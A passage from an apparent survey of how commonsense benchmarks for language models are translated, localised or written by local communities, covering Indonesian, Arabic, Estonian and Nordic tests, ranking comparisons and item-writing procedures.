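| Local inference | Mang Tarya planted his rice thirty days ago and is weeding today. His son can come home for one weekend and wants to help with the next weeding. When should he come? | In about three weeks | In about six weeks |

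The local name item tests whether someone can work out why a farmer would deal with wild grass. Replacing "ngarambét" with a nonsense word doesn't change the task, so a wrong answer suggests a problem with general reasoning or with the language of the item. The local fact item tests vocabulary, because it takes no reasoning if you know the word, and even a good reasoner who doesn't know it has to guess.

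The local inference item needs both a local fact and a reasoning step. The son has to know that the next weeding comes about fifty days after planting, and then subtract thirty. This item is the only one of the three with no local word apart from the farmer's name, so a search for words that translate badly would miss it, although it depends most on local practice. It would also need careful checking before use, because farmers in another district may keep a different calendar, and a Sundanese speaker who grew up in a city may not know when to weed rice. For that speaker, the item would test specialist knowledge, like the woodworking terms removed from PIQA.

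A little arithmetic makes the difference more precise. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about cultural norms, links each question to three norms and splits the probability of a right answer according to how many of them the model knows. For an item that depends on a single practice, the same idea gives:

P(right) = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *g*

Here *q* is the probability that the test taker knows the practice, *r* is the probability of a right answer if they do, and *g* is the probability of a right answer if they don't. The difference *r* − *g* measures how much the item depends on local knowledge. It is about zero for the local name item, because *r* and *g* are both close to 1. It is about 0.5 for the local fact item, because *r* is close to 1 and someone without the knowledge must guess between two options. For the local inference item, *g* is also about 0.5, but *r* can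 be lower than 1 because someone who knows the calendar may still get the sum wrong.

*CultureForest* also has a setting in which the prompt includes the relevant norms, which in effect sets *q* to 1. If a tester did this with the three items, the local name item would hardly change. The local fact item would become pointless, because the prompt would contain the answer. The local inference item would still require reasoning, so a model that then failed it would be failing at reasoning rather than lacking local knowledge.

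The mix of items also affects what a total score means. Suppose a two-option test has 100 items about Sundanese life, of which 60 only use local names and 40 need local knowledge. A model that reasons well but knows nothing about Sundanese life would answer about 60 items correctly in the first group and, by guessing, about 20 in the second, for a score of about 80%.

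## Does a translated test measure the same thing as a locally written one?

Most commonsense tests in languages other than English are translations from English, so they have hardly any items that require local knowledge. Even a test about Sundanese life may have too few items that require Sundanese knowledge. Testers mostly want to know which of several models is best, or how good a model is in a particular language. Translated tests are fairly reliable for choosing between models, at least on factual questions, but they are often misleading about how well a model does in one language.

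### How COPA and the Story Cloze Test reached other languages

Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020), in *XCOPA*, translated 600 COPA items into 11 languages, including Estonian, Tamil, Haitian Creole and a variety of Quechua. They paid one translator per language about £15 an hour for 12 to 20 hours of work, so each translated test cost roughly £180 to £300 in wages. They had also tried crowd workers, who were cheaper and faster but translated badly.

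XCOPA's translators had to keep each item's causal link and correct answer, but they could change details. If a language had no word for something, they could borrow one, describe the thing or replace it, so "peach" might become "a juicy fruit" or a santol, a fruit better known in Southeast Asia. In the Tamil and Haitian Creole versions, a faucet became a pipe. The Tamil translator spelled out "bowling ball" phonetically, which doesn't explain the object to readers who have never seen one. These changes localise the test a little, but every situation still comes from an American writer.

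Grammar forced other changes. English verb forms distinguish a background state ("I was expecting company") from an event ("I tidied up my house"). Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian have no grammatical tense, so readers may have to work out the timing from context, which matters a little in a test of cause and effect.

The answer key barely changed. Each translator answered every English item before translating it, and the majority answer went into the key. On the 100 validation items, the majority always matched the English key, although at least one translator disagreed on 16 of them. Ponti and colleagues attributed 14 of these disagreements to ambiguity and two to culture. In one ambiguous item, a detective who reveals an anomaly in a case might either finalise his theory or scrap it. One of the two cultural items asked why a judge pounded a gavel, which is easy for people who know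 that American judges do this to quieten a courtroom.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the translations than it looks, because the translators were reading English when they chose their answers. All were fluent in English and had at least an undergraduate education, so they were probably more likely than most speakers of Quechua or Tamil to know about gavels. Ponti and colleagues also had four native Italian speakers answer the Italian translations, and the four agreed closely with one another. That check would be more informative in a language whose speakers live less like Americans.

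Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) created XStoryCloze to test the new models they present in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*. They had professionals translate about 1,870 Story Cloze items into ten languages, including Basque, Burmese and Telugu. In a footnote, they warn that translated tests can exaggerate how well a model's skills transfer between languages, and they strongly encourage other researchers to collect data in each language instead.

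### What goes wrong in translation

The effects are easiest to see where researchers translated the same commonsense test both by hand and by machine. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) did this with WinoGrande in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*. Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two nouns that could fill it. In one item, a door opened louder than a window because the ___ had less grease on its hinges.

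A translation student and a professional translator worked through all 1,767 test items and adapted 53 of them (3%) to Estonian life. One English item asks whether a woman in the city or a woman in the desert often sees a cactus in her yard. In the Estonian version, one woman lives on the mainland and the other on an island, and the plant is a juniper, which Estonians associate with islands. Ojastu and colleagues cite an assessment of WinoGrande translations in 11 African languages in which 20.6% of the items were judged culturally inappropriate. The two figures are based on different standards, but they suggest that translation works better the closer a community's daily life is to the one in the original.

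Ojastu and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, translate the test. In one English item, a girl ate less beans than meat because the ___ made her full. The machine translation used a singular verb for "made", so only "meat" fitted, and a model could choose it by grammar alone. In another item, a dog biting a cat became a cat biting a dog. The student compared 1,617 of the machine translations with the English and found that the meaning had changed in 15.2% of them. A much longer prompt, with worked examples and a list of Estonian names, reduced this only to 11.8%.

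Five commercial models from 2025 averaged 88.2% on the English test, 87.8% on the human translation and 81.4% on the machine translation with the simpler prompt. A tester who had only the machine translation would conclude that these models were about seven points worse in Estonian, but the gap on the human translation was less than half a point. Some of the difference arises because the human translators also repaired 89 items that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in English. Four open models, which anyone can run, fell from 80.3% in English to 74.8% on the human translation, and machine translation roughly doubled that drop.

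Translating the question and the options separately can cause a similar leak through grammatical gender, according to *Recovered in Translation* (2026). A translation can also lose the answer. Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, gave three translation programs pairs of English statements with opposite meanings. One program produced the same Swahili sentence for the claims that a refrigerator causes ham to cook and that it doesn't. The worst of the three did this with 113 of 710 Swahili pairs, compared with 5 of 710 in Spanish. The English statements were stilted, and the programs translated each one without context, so a normal benchmark would probably have fewer such errors. But an automatic check that compares the meaning of a sentence with that of its translation accepted both translations in 78 of the 113 pairs, although at least one in each pair must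 be wrong.

The way a test is translated can change which model scores higher. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares a model with versions of it trained further in Greek. On 250 school maths problems translated into Greek by people, the original model scored 95.6% and one of the retrained versions scored 93.6%. On machine-translated problems, the original scored 90.7% and the retrained version 95.3%. The extra training data and the machine translations came from the same family of commercial models, so the retrained version had probably been trained on text in a similar style.

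### Reading the Icelandic tests

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) reviewed samples of 12 tests available for Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. One test was a machine translation of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark in which a model chooses how a short description continues. None of the three marked any of its 250 sampled items as valid. The sample from the Icelandic WinoGrande, which people had translated and localised, had no severely flawed items.

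Some of the errors would be hard to find without reading the items. In one machine-translated science test, the translator, apparently told to use Icelandic names, changed Louis Pasteur to Louis Guðmundsson. Another version of the same test has an item that consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" written 399 times. Human work had problems too. One set of questions that was neither machine-translated nor model-written pairs a question about the capital of Bolivia with an answer about Kim Jong-Un.

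The three readers knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. They often disagreed about whether a HellaSwag item was flawed or severely flawed. Most importantly, they didn't measure how the errors affected the comparison of models, and a benchmark with many bad items could still rank models correctly.

### Comparing two rankings

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 29 models in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. It made seven comparisons between machine translations of MMLU, an English exam-style test, and tests that people had written in the language itself. All of these tests cover school, professional or factual knowledge, so the results apply to commonsense tests only by analogy.

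To compare the two rankings in each pairing, they used Kendall's tau. It is easiest to understand by taking every possible pair of models and checking whether both tests put the same one ahead. Leaving out ties, for which their version makes a correction, the formula is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a translated test ranks four models A, B, C, D and the locally written test ranks them A, C, B, D. The tests agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

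The 29 models form 406 pairs. Agreement was highest for Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams. Its tau was 0.89, which means the translated and native tests ranked roughly 22 pairs in opposite order. Agreement was lowest for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events. Its tau was 0.51, or roughly 100 pairs in opposite order.

The models ranged from under one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 100 billion, and a very large model will usually beat a very small one on any test. The two rankings could therefore have a high tau even if the tests had little else in common. Thellmann and colleagues point out that an earlier meta-analysis of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks didn't control for model size.

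### What the translated score adds

Their solution was to measure incremental validity, which is how much a score improves a prediction that already uses other information. They fitted two equations to the 29 models:

- Equation 1 predicts a model's native score from its size and its language proficiency.
- Equation 2 predicts it from size, proficiency and the translated MMLU score.

Size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and proficiency is the model's score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, in the same language. R² is the share of the variation in native scores that an equation accounts for, and its increase from equation 1 to equation 2 is what the translated test adds. For Skolprov, size and proficiency alone gave an R² of .856, and the translated score raised it to .984. This gain of .128 was the largest of the seven.

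With only 29 models, such a gain could be due to chance or depend on a few related models. Thellmann and colleagues therefore called an effect robust only if the gain was statistically significant, the translated score kept a positive weight when they resampled the models at random, and that weight stayed positive and significant when they left out each of the 17 model families in turn. They called an effect marginal if it was significant but failed another condition, and null if the gain wasn't significant and the resampled weight could be zero.

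| Native test | Culturally sensitive items | Kendall's tau | R² from size and proficiency | Added R² | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish exams) | 14% | 0.89 | .856 | .128 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian exam questions) | 69% | 0.87 | .890 | .076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes) | 86% | 0.85 | .934 | .041 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 45% | 0.88 | .954 | .024 | Robust |
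| INCLUDE (Estonian exam questions) | 17% | 0.72 | .818 | .059 | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | .951 | .009 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | .353 | .035 | Null |

The added R² has to be read alongside the previous column because size and proficiency leave different amounts of variation unexplained on each test. The gain is larger on SwedishFacts than on the Estonian school exams, but size and proficiency already explained 95.4% of the variation on the Estonian exams, and the translated score accounted for more than half of the rest. On SwedishFacts, nearly two thirds of the variation remained, and the translated score accounted for only about a twentieth of it. On Skolprov, the translated score accounted for nearly nine tenths of the remaining variation.

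Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test is a better substitute for a native one when their content overlaps. The share of culturally sensitive items, which they estimated with a language model, doesn't explain the pattern alone. The Norwegian quizzes are full of local material, yet the translated test had a robust effect. The Estonian exam questions have little local material, and the effect was only marginal, perhaps because that test has just 224 items. The Norwegian result may arise because models trained on more or better text know more about many subjects at once, including Norway.

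The translated score most clearly failed to help on SwedishFacts, the only one of the tests in which models write a short answer instead of choosing from options. This may be because MMLU has no questions about Swedish celebrities, because choosing and writing answers are different tasks, or both. When Thellmann and colleagues added each model's English MMLU score as another control, the evidence for SwedishFacts became mixed and the other six effects remained significant. The translated scores therefore probably added information beyond the English scores.

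The study has other limits. It used only DeepL for translation, and all five languages are from northern Europe. It could include only models of known size, which left out the strongest commercial models. Model size, proficiency and translated scores are also correlated, so the exact weights in the equations are uncertain.

It isn't clear how far this would carry over to common sense. A question about gravity has the same answer in Uppsala and Ohio, and much of MMLU is like that. Some commonsense items also have the same answer everywhere, such as the one about the man losing his balance on a ladder, but the Jakarta item about the school bus doesn't. So a translated commonsense test should predict scores on a local one well if most local items only use local names, but not if most need local knowledge.

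### Same ranking, different scores

Neither tau nor the added R² can detect a difference that affects all models equally. If every model scored 20 points lower on the Danish citizenship test than on Danish MMLU, both measures would be the same as if there were no gap. Anyone relying on the MMLU scores would still greatly overestimate how much the models know about Denmark.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) measured this kind of difference in 31 languages. For each language, native speakers wrote 500 factual questions about popular Wikipedia pages, after other annotators had removed topics that are well known worldwide. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages, so a model could answer two sets of questions in Bengali, for example, one written by native speakers and one translated from English.

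They tested 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, and their average scores across languages hardly differed, but the differences within single languages were large. Depending on the language, GPT-4o scored between 22 points lower and 14 points higher on the local questions than on the translated ones. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the range was from 21 points lower to 15 points higher. These gaps cancel out when scores are averaged across languages, so the averages don't show them.

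The ranking of languages by score also changed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.54. A developer deciding which languages needed the most work would have reached quite different conclusions from the two sets.

These gaps don't all come from local content. Models did better on the Tagalog questions than on those in almost any other language, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier ones. Hupkes and Bogoychev also translated the local questions into English, and most models did worse on the translations even though they are generally stronger in English. This suggests that models recall some of what they know about a place more easily in the local language.

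Results for newer models support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 1,064 questions that native speakers had written from local sources in 11 language groups. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 67.9% correctly, and most others scored below 50%. The models ranked very differently on SimpleQA, an English test of short factual questions. But SimpleQA is not a translated test, so the two tests differ in language, subject matter and questions all at once.

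### Choosing between them

Translation is cheap, gives every language the same items, and can reach languages for which nobody has paid for a local test. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) used machine translation to extend several tests, including XCOPA and XStoryCloze, to nearly 200 languages. According to Thellmann and colleagues' summary, the results broadly tracked those on human translations. An older model, XLM-R, scored 81.5% on the French stories and 50.8% on those in Fon, a West African language. The Fon score is about chance level, but it's unclear whether the model or the translation program was at fault.

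A translated test is the right choice for comparing a model's reasoning in Tamil and English, because both versions should contain the same items. The answers can't depend on where people live, and native speakers have to check the translations. *Global PIQA* follows this approach for its culturally neutral items, which native speakers corrected after machine translation.

Translated tests are also good enough for a first comparison of several models. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that replacing human translations with machine ones lowered every model's average score but hardly changed the ranking. The Greek result suggests that the ranking can change when a model has been trained on the translator's output. Scoring a few hundred human-translated items separately would reveal the problem at little cost.

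Localised tests suit situations that happen everywhere but contain details that would puzzle local readers. They need more skilled work than translation, because whoever changes a cactus to a juniper must also make sure the answer still follows.

A claim that a model understands everyday life in a particular place needs a locally written test. A translator can replace a peach with a santol, but can't add a situation that the English writers never thought of, such as a child kissing the parents' hands before school.

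## How do communities write their own stories and questions?

A benchmark needs hundreds of situations like the child kissing the parents' hands, and someone has to think of each one. Researchers have a fairly standard way of collecting them. They choose topics from daily life, hire people who know the place, and give them guidelines for writing the items. A second local person then answers each item without seeing the answer key. The researchers discard or repair items that fail this check, and record the place and topic of those that pass.

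Localising an English test would be less work than writing a new one, but changing the names of wedding guests doesn't establish whether they may sit on the floor and eat with their hands. The researcher Fajri Koto gives this example in *Measuring cultural commonsense in the Arabic-speaking world with a new benchmark* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi.

Koto has worked on several locally written tests, which is partly why they resemble one another. *Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories in Indonesian* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2022) presents IndoCloze, 2,335 Indonesian stories in the story cloze format. COPAL-ID, by Wibowo and colleagues, followed in 2023. *IndoCulture* (Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) covers eleven Indonesian provinces, and *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture* (Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues, 2025) uses much the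 same procedure in 13 countries to build ArabCulture. The smallest of these tests is FormaMentis, 120 Italian items in the style of PIQA, which De Santis and Alazraki (2025) describe in *Culturally Grounded Physical Commonsense Reasoning in Italian and English*, written for a shared task.

### What each step prevents

Without a list of topics, writers keep returning to the same few subjects, as PIQA's writers did with kitchen and garage tools. Mahendra and colleagues drew up 12 topics with 66 subtopics in discussion with Indonesians, and told writers how many items to write on each. A writer's 150 items had to include two on breakfast, two on inheritance, five on relations with neighbours and one on cutlery. Sadallah and colleagues adapted this list with native speakers from nine countries. Their version has 54 subtopics, with five items each on the meals eaten before dawn and after sunset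 during Ramadan. Wibowo and colleagues instead set quotas by type of item. Of each writer's 110 items, about 50 had to depend on a local term, 50 on a custom and 10 on language.

Careful hiring keeps out writers who don't know a place firsthand. Mahendra and colleagues asked 58 applicants for sample items about their own province and chose two from each province, 22 in total, who had all lived there for at least ten years. Sadallah and colleagues hired two people per country under the same ten-year rule and required their parents to come from the country and live there. Koto and colleagues hired seven of the ten university students who had each written a trial story. Wibowo and colleagues used five writers who were all raised in Indonesia and familiar with life in Jakarta.

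Researchers also have to keep the writers they hire. Koto and colleagues asked seven students to write 500 stories each within a month. They estimated this would take about five days of full-time work, which means writing a hundred stories a day. Three of the students didn't finish. Mahendra and colleagues gave their writers two months to write 150 items each but still fell short of their target, and couldn't find replacement writers in the provinces concerned. Their benchmark has 299 items about West Sumatra but only 103 about East Nusa Tenggara.

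Guidelines are meant to help writers avoid items that are too obscure and items that could come from anywhere. De Santis and Alazraki wanted questions that an average native speaker could answer but that depended on something specific to Italian life, such as the wreath that students wear at graduation or *ruzzola*, a traditional country sport. They also banned writers from translating PIQA items or using language models. Sadallah and colleagues added a one-hour workshop and a pilot study because people can interpret guidelines differently.

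Mahendra and colleagues had writers create distractors, or wrong answer options, by changing an object or activity in the right answer, preferably to one that would be right in another region. In one item, Mrs Gabe from North Sumatra wants to buy cloth as a gift for her daughter-in-law, and the options are *ulos*, *koffo* and *lantung*. All three are traditional Indonesian cloths, so general knowledge about gifts doesn't help. Only ulos, which the Batak people weave, comes from North Sumatra.

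Next, the second person answers the item with the options shuffled. A wrong answer suggests that the key is wrong or that more than one option is defensible. Mahendra and colleagues had the two writers from each province answer each other's items and discarded every item the partner got wrong. Sadallah and colleagues did the same, after a team member from each country had corrected the drafts or sent them back. Both projects let people look up answers they were unsure of. This makes the check good at finding errors in the key but poor at finding trivia, because an item that a local person has to look up isn't common sense but can still pass.

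Wibowo and colleagues had two reviewers check each item. De Santis and Alazraki had a second native speaker answer six yes-or-no questions about each item, including whether Italians commonly have the knowledge it requires and whether the wrong option is at least somewhat plausible. They revised any item that got a "no" and repeated the whole questionnaire. Koto and colleagues checked only a sample of 100 stories. Two students who hadn't written any of the stories each got 99 right.

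Recording each item's place and topic lets testers see where a model fails. Mahendra and colleagues also marked whether each item was specific to its province, and 76% were. Three of the models they studied most closely scored 12 to 13 points lower on those items than on the rest. In ArabCulture, 74% of the Egyptian items but only 6% of the Jordanian ones are specific to their country, presumably because Jordan shares many customs with its neighbours.

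| Test | Writers | Topics | Checks | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndoCloze | 7 students | Daily life, with examples | Two people answered a sample of 100 | 2,335 |
| COPAL-ID | 5 | Quotas for terms, customs and language | Two blind reviewers per item, repeated until at least 550 passed | 559 |
| IndoCulture | 22, from 11 provinces | 12, with 66 subtopics | The partner's check cut 3,162 items to 2,801, then two of the makers cut them to 2,429 | 2,429 |
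| ArabCulture | 26, from 13 countries | 12, with 54 subtopics | 3,606 of a planned 3,900 passed the first check, and the partner's check removed 124 | 3,482 |
| FormaMentis | Native speakers | Household, cuisine, entertainment | Six questions, with failed items rewritten | 120 |

Mahendra and colleagues discarded 23% of the items their writers submitted. About half were removed in the partner's check, and two of the dataset's makers removed the rest for being badly written, ambiguous or too easy to guess. In ArabCulture, the partner's check removed only 3% of the items. The more likely reason is that someone had already repaired the drafts, though its writers may have been more careful.

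### The item about the parents' hands

Wibowo and colleagues published their guideline along with samples of accepted and rejected drafts, so readers can follow the item about the parents' hands from the instructions to the finished test.

The guideline begins with examples, including one about a boy who has just been circumcised. The correct continuation is that he receives a lot of money, a common gift on that occasion, and the distractor is that his family books a holiday.

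One writer chose the custom of kissing your parents' hands when you leave home. The draft has the premise "I am going to school" and the options "I kiss my parents' hands" and "I wait for the school bus". This is an effect item, and writers aimed for equal numbers of cause and effect items.

Two other writers then received each draft without knowing which option was right. They picked one and commented if they saw a problem. An item passed immediately if both picked the right option and neither commented. Otherwise, all five writers discussed whether to accept, rephrase or replace it. Several drafts failed at this point:

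- One had a man going to the police station to renew his motorcycle licence. A reviewer pointed out that he would have to go to a different office, and the writers kept the item after correcting it.
- In another, a signalling failure delayed trains instead of flights. The writers rejected it because that happens everywhere.
- A third blamed a long delay on a particular airline, and the writers rejected it because it spread a stereotype about a real company.

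A program also compared the wording of the drafts and found 71 groups of similar ones. The school draft closely resembled another, in which a child leaving for school kisses either the parents' hands or their foreheads. Although that item was good, the writers kept only one of the two and replaced the other. Items could still share a subject. The writers kept two about dengue fever because each used the disease differently.

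The writer then labelled the item as culture, a second writer checked the label, and a third reviewed the labels across the whole set. The writer also produced a colloquial version, because people in Jakarta rarely speak standard Indonesian to one another. In the guideline's example, the standard sentence *Saya sedang dalam perjalanan ke sana* ("I am on my way there") becomes *Gw otw* in a message to a friend. Another writer checked that the new version sounded natural and meant the same.

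In the published item, the person leaving for school is a younger sibling in kindergarten. Finally, people who hadn't worked on the test answered all 559 items, two for the standard version and two for the colloquial one. They weren't allowed to use search engines or chatbots, and they earned a small bonus for each right answer. On the kindergarten item, all of them chose the parents' hands, while at most one of the models did.

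### Scores at publication and since

| Test | Chance level | People | Best model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndoCloze (2022) | 50% | 99% on a sample | IndoBERT, 81.0% |
| COPAL-ID (2023) | 50% | 95% | GPT-4, 92.1% |
| IndoCulture (2024) | 33% | 100% | GPT-4, 75.9% |
| ArabCulture (2025) | 33% | 100% | GPT-4o, 90.0% |

As with the Story Cloze Test, the two scores of 100% don't show how hard the tests are, because the makers had discarded the items that people got wrong. COPAL-ID's 95% is more informative because it comes from people outside the project, and the makers kept the items those people missed. De Santis and Alazraki published no scores for FormaMentis.

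The model scores from 2022 to 2024 are out of date. Koto and colleagues tested IndoBERT, a small Indonesian model from 2020, after training it on 1,000 of their stories. On COPAL-ID, ChatGPT scored 76.7%, and the best openly available model, Sailor-7B, scored 73.9%. They scored 14 and 3 points higher, respectively, on the Indonesian translation of COPA. GPT-4 was already within three points of the human scorers in 2023, so COPAL-ID probably can't distinguish between today's strongest models.

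Kartiyasa, Cao and Li (2026), in *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding*, tested models built for Southeast Asian languages on IndoCulture. The strongest, a version of Sailor2 with 20 billion parameters, scored 75.4% without added passages, about the same as GPT-4 two years earlier. When they added 20 passages to each question, retrieved from Indonesian Wikipedia and from facts extracted from Indonesian social science journals, the score rose to 81.4%. This suggests that about a quarter of the model's errors came from missing facts that were already available in writing.

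Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *No Shortcuts to Culture*, turned 1,847 province-specific IndoCulture items into harder two-step questions. They replaced the province's name with a clue, such as that people there perform the Tor-tor dance at important ceremonies, so a correct answer required identifying the province and knowing the practice. In Indonesian, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.0% and GPT-5 scored 81.4%, while three Indonesian graduates working without reference tools averaged 70.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also written the questions and helped check them, which may have raised its score a little. Some faulty questions probably remained, since the automatic filter accepted about one bad item for every four good ones.

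The graduates identified the province 95% of the time, so their errors were mostly about the local practice. On questions about Bali and the western and central parts of Java, the graduates scored 84% and the strongest models 86%. On provinces farther from the country's centre, such as Papua and Aceh, the graduates scored 65% and the models 77%. IndoCulture's 100% came from people who each answered about their own province, not all eleven. A model can therefore know less about Aceh than an Acehnese person does and still know more about Indonesia as a whole than most Indonesians.

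The scoring method also affects the results. Sadallah and colleagues scored each open model twice, once by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters and once by comparing the probabilities of the completed sentences. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters, got 80% with letters and 40% with sentences, perhaps because rare local words make the right sentences less probable. A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model knows the practice. When Mahendra and colleagues asked for explanations on 200 items, GPT-4 gave a faulty one for about a third of the items it had answered correctly.

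### Does naming the place help?

Some locally written items have a single right answer only if the test taker knows where they take place. Without the province, only Mrs Gabe's name might suggest that ulos is a better gift than koffo. Mahendra et al. and Sadallah et al. therefore ran every item three times, with no location, with a broad one (Indonesia, or a region such as the Gulf) and with a specific one (the province, or the region and country).

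| Test | Model | No place | Broad place | Specific place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndoCulture | GPT-4 | 69.1% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| IndoCulture | Llama-3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 68.5% | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| IndoCulture | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 47.6% | 47.6% | 47.3% |
| ArabCulture | GPT-4o | 88.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| ArabCulture | Llama-3.3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 75.4% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
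| ArabCulture | Jais-v3 Chat, 30 billion parameters | 60.1% | 56.2% | 54.0% |

In the Indonesian test, naming the province raised the larger models' scores by five to seven points but did little for most small ones, since the word "Aceh" only helps a model that already knows something about Aceh. Some of GPT-4's gain probably also comes from items that had no definite answer until the prompt named the province.

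In the Arab results, GPT-4o gained slightly, while two other models, including one built for Arabic, Jais, lost four to six points. Sadallah and colleagues point out that some items give away their location by mentioning a landmark or a national event, so the "no place" prompt sometimes indicated a place anyway. That may partly explain why the gains are small, but it can't explain the losses, which may have more to do with how sensitive these models are to any change in the prompt.

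For COPAL-ID, Wibowo and colleagues asked models to answer from the perspective of someone used to Jakartan culture. This raised GPT-4's score from 89.8% to 92.1% when the prompt also included five solved examples, and from 83.0% to 86.6% when it didn't. The open models' scores barely changed. The human scorers were also told to choose what was likelier in Indonesia and Jakarta, so their scores are not quite comparable with those of models that got no such advice. One of their practice questions asks how a brother celebrates after the national badminton team wins a cup, and the instructions explain that he buys pizza, since most small shops can't sell beer.

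### Whose daily life gets into the test?

IndoCulture has only two writers per province, and they check each other's work. If both come from the provincial capital, a city habit can be mistaken for the custom of the whole province. In IndoCloze, four students among the seven writers each finished their 500 stories, and together they wrote about 2,000 of the 2,335 stories (86%). Even Global PIQA, with about 350 contributors, averaged fewer than three per language variety.

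The obvious remedy is to hire more writers and have each write less, but that is expensive, and Mahendra and colleagues already couldn't find enough people. Recording who wrote each item costs almost nothing, and a tester could then leave out one writer's items at a time to see whether a model's score changes much. Checkers from a different town would also help, although a few more people still can't show how much a whole community disagrees.

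The writers are also unusually well educated. All seven IndoCloze writers were students, and 19 of the 22 IndoCulture writers had a university degree. Their ages ranged from 21 to 35. Sadallah and colleagues required a high school diploma and treated higher degrees as an advantage. These rules make sense for the job of writing clear sentences to a specification, but they exclude many of the people who know most about some of the topics. Each IndoCulture writer had to produce six items on planting and harvest, and a 25-year-old graduate may know these customs mainly from relatives or reading.

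People who know a practice could contribute to a benchmark without writing the items themselves. Researchers could interview farmers and market traders, turn what they say into items, and then read the items aloud to other farmers to check them. This would be slower than hiring graduates, but only some topics would need it.

People asked to write about their culture also tend to write about weddings, funerals, festivals and food, and the quotas add to this. IndoCulture and ArabCulture each assign 42 of a writer's 150 items to weddings, deaths and holidays. IndoCulture assigns another 22 to food and only 10 to daily activities, a topic that covers mornings, afternoons, evenings, leisure, the house and transport.

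This emphasis could hide a weakness in models. Among questions that all three of their strongest models got wrong, Permadi and colleagues found that the models often chose a famous ceremonial practice over an ordinary one. Asked about a casual meal out in Aceh, the models chose *kuah beulangong*, an elaborate curry for ceremonies, over grilled meat. For Papua, they chose sharing a slaughtered pig with relatives and neighbours, though people there commonly sell the meat at a market by the kilogram.

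It is less clear that models generally do worse on daily routines than on ceremonies. On country-specific items in ArabCulture, GPT-4o scored 79% on daily activities and 89% on weddings, but on province-specific items in IndoCulture, GPT-4 scored 76% on daily activities and 67% on weddings. Either way, a test made up mostly of ceremonies is a poor measure of how well a model handles everyday life.

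As a partial remedy, Sadallah and colleagues raised the quota for daily activities to 24 and split it into specific prompts, such as what people do on the way to work, with colleagues, or after getting home. Asking about a moment in the day seems more likely to produce an ordinary answer than asking about "culture".

Even in locally written tests, the wrong ending can be easy to spot without reading the story. In one IndoCloze story, Rani and Rina go to a comic shop after school and buy their favourite comic. The right ending is that they read it together at home, and the wrong one is that they tear it in two. Koto and colleagues found that IndoBERT picked the right ending 76.1% of the time without seeing the story and 81.0% of the time with all four sentences. Of the 31 points it scored above chance, 26 came from the endings alone. The original English test had the same problem.

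This also helps explain why researchers disagree about how cultural IndoCloze is. *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) used it as source material for new stories because it has Indonesian cultural elements, while Mahendra and colleagues describe it as lacking local nuance. Both descriptions are reasonable because the stories have Indonesian names, streets and food but can test knowledge that isn't specific to Indonesia, such as that people don't usually tear up a comic they have just bought.

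Stricter guidelines don't entirely prevent this. The COPAL-ID writers accepted a draft about a case of dengue fever in a neighbourhood, where the residents either have the area sprayed or call a detective. Anyone who knows that dengue is a disease can rule out the detective. In another of the guidelines' examples, a man shouts "You're a dog!" because his friend is either annoying or "cute and sweet". An English speaker would very likely get this right, although the guidelines describe it as impossible to answer without knowing Indonesian culture. Because the five writers already knew the answers, they must have found it hard to judge how an outsider would guess.

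Having people from another country answer the items would show which ones need local knowledge. Another easy check is to give a model only the answer options and examine the items it still gets right. Writing closer distractors also helps. De Santis and Alazraki required the two solutions to differ by only one or two words, apart from changes that Italian grammar forces, and Mahendra and colleagues asked for distractors that would be right elsewhere. To write these well, writers need to know something about other places. For example, the school bus works as a distractor because somebody in Jakarta knew how children get to school in other countries.

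## Can a language model write the local stories?

Finding and keeping local writers is hard, as IndoCulture and IndoCloze report, while a language model can write thousands of stories in a day. Researchers have checked whether the model-written stories show local life as well as those by local writers, and whether the endings marked correct are correct.

### Six models and two languages

The Javanese and Sundanese study by Pranida, Genadi and Koto, which includes the gudeg and ngarambét items, first appeared as a preprint. Its conference version, *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (November 2025), compares story cloze items from three sources.

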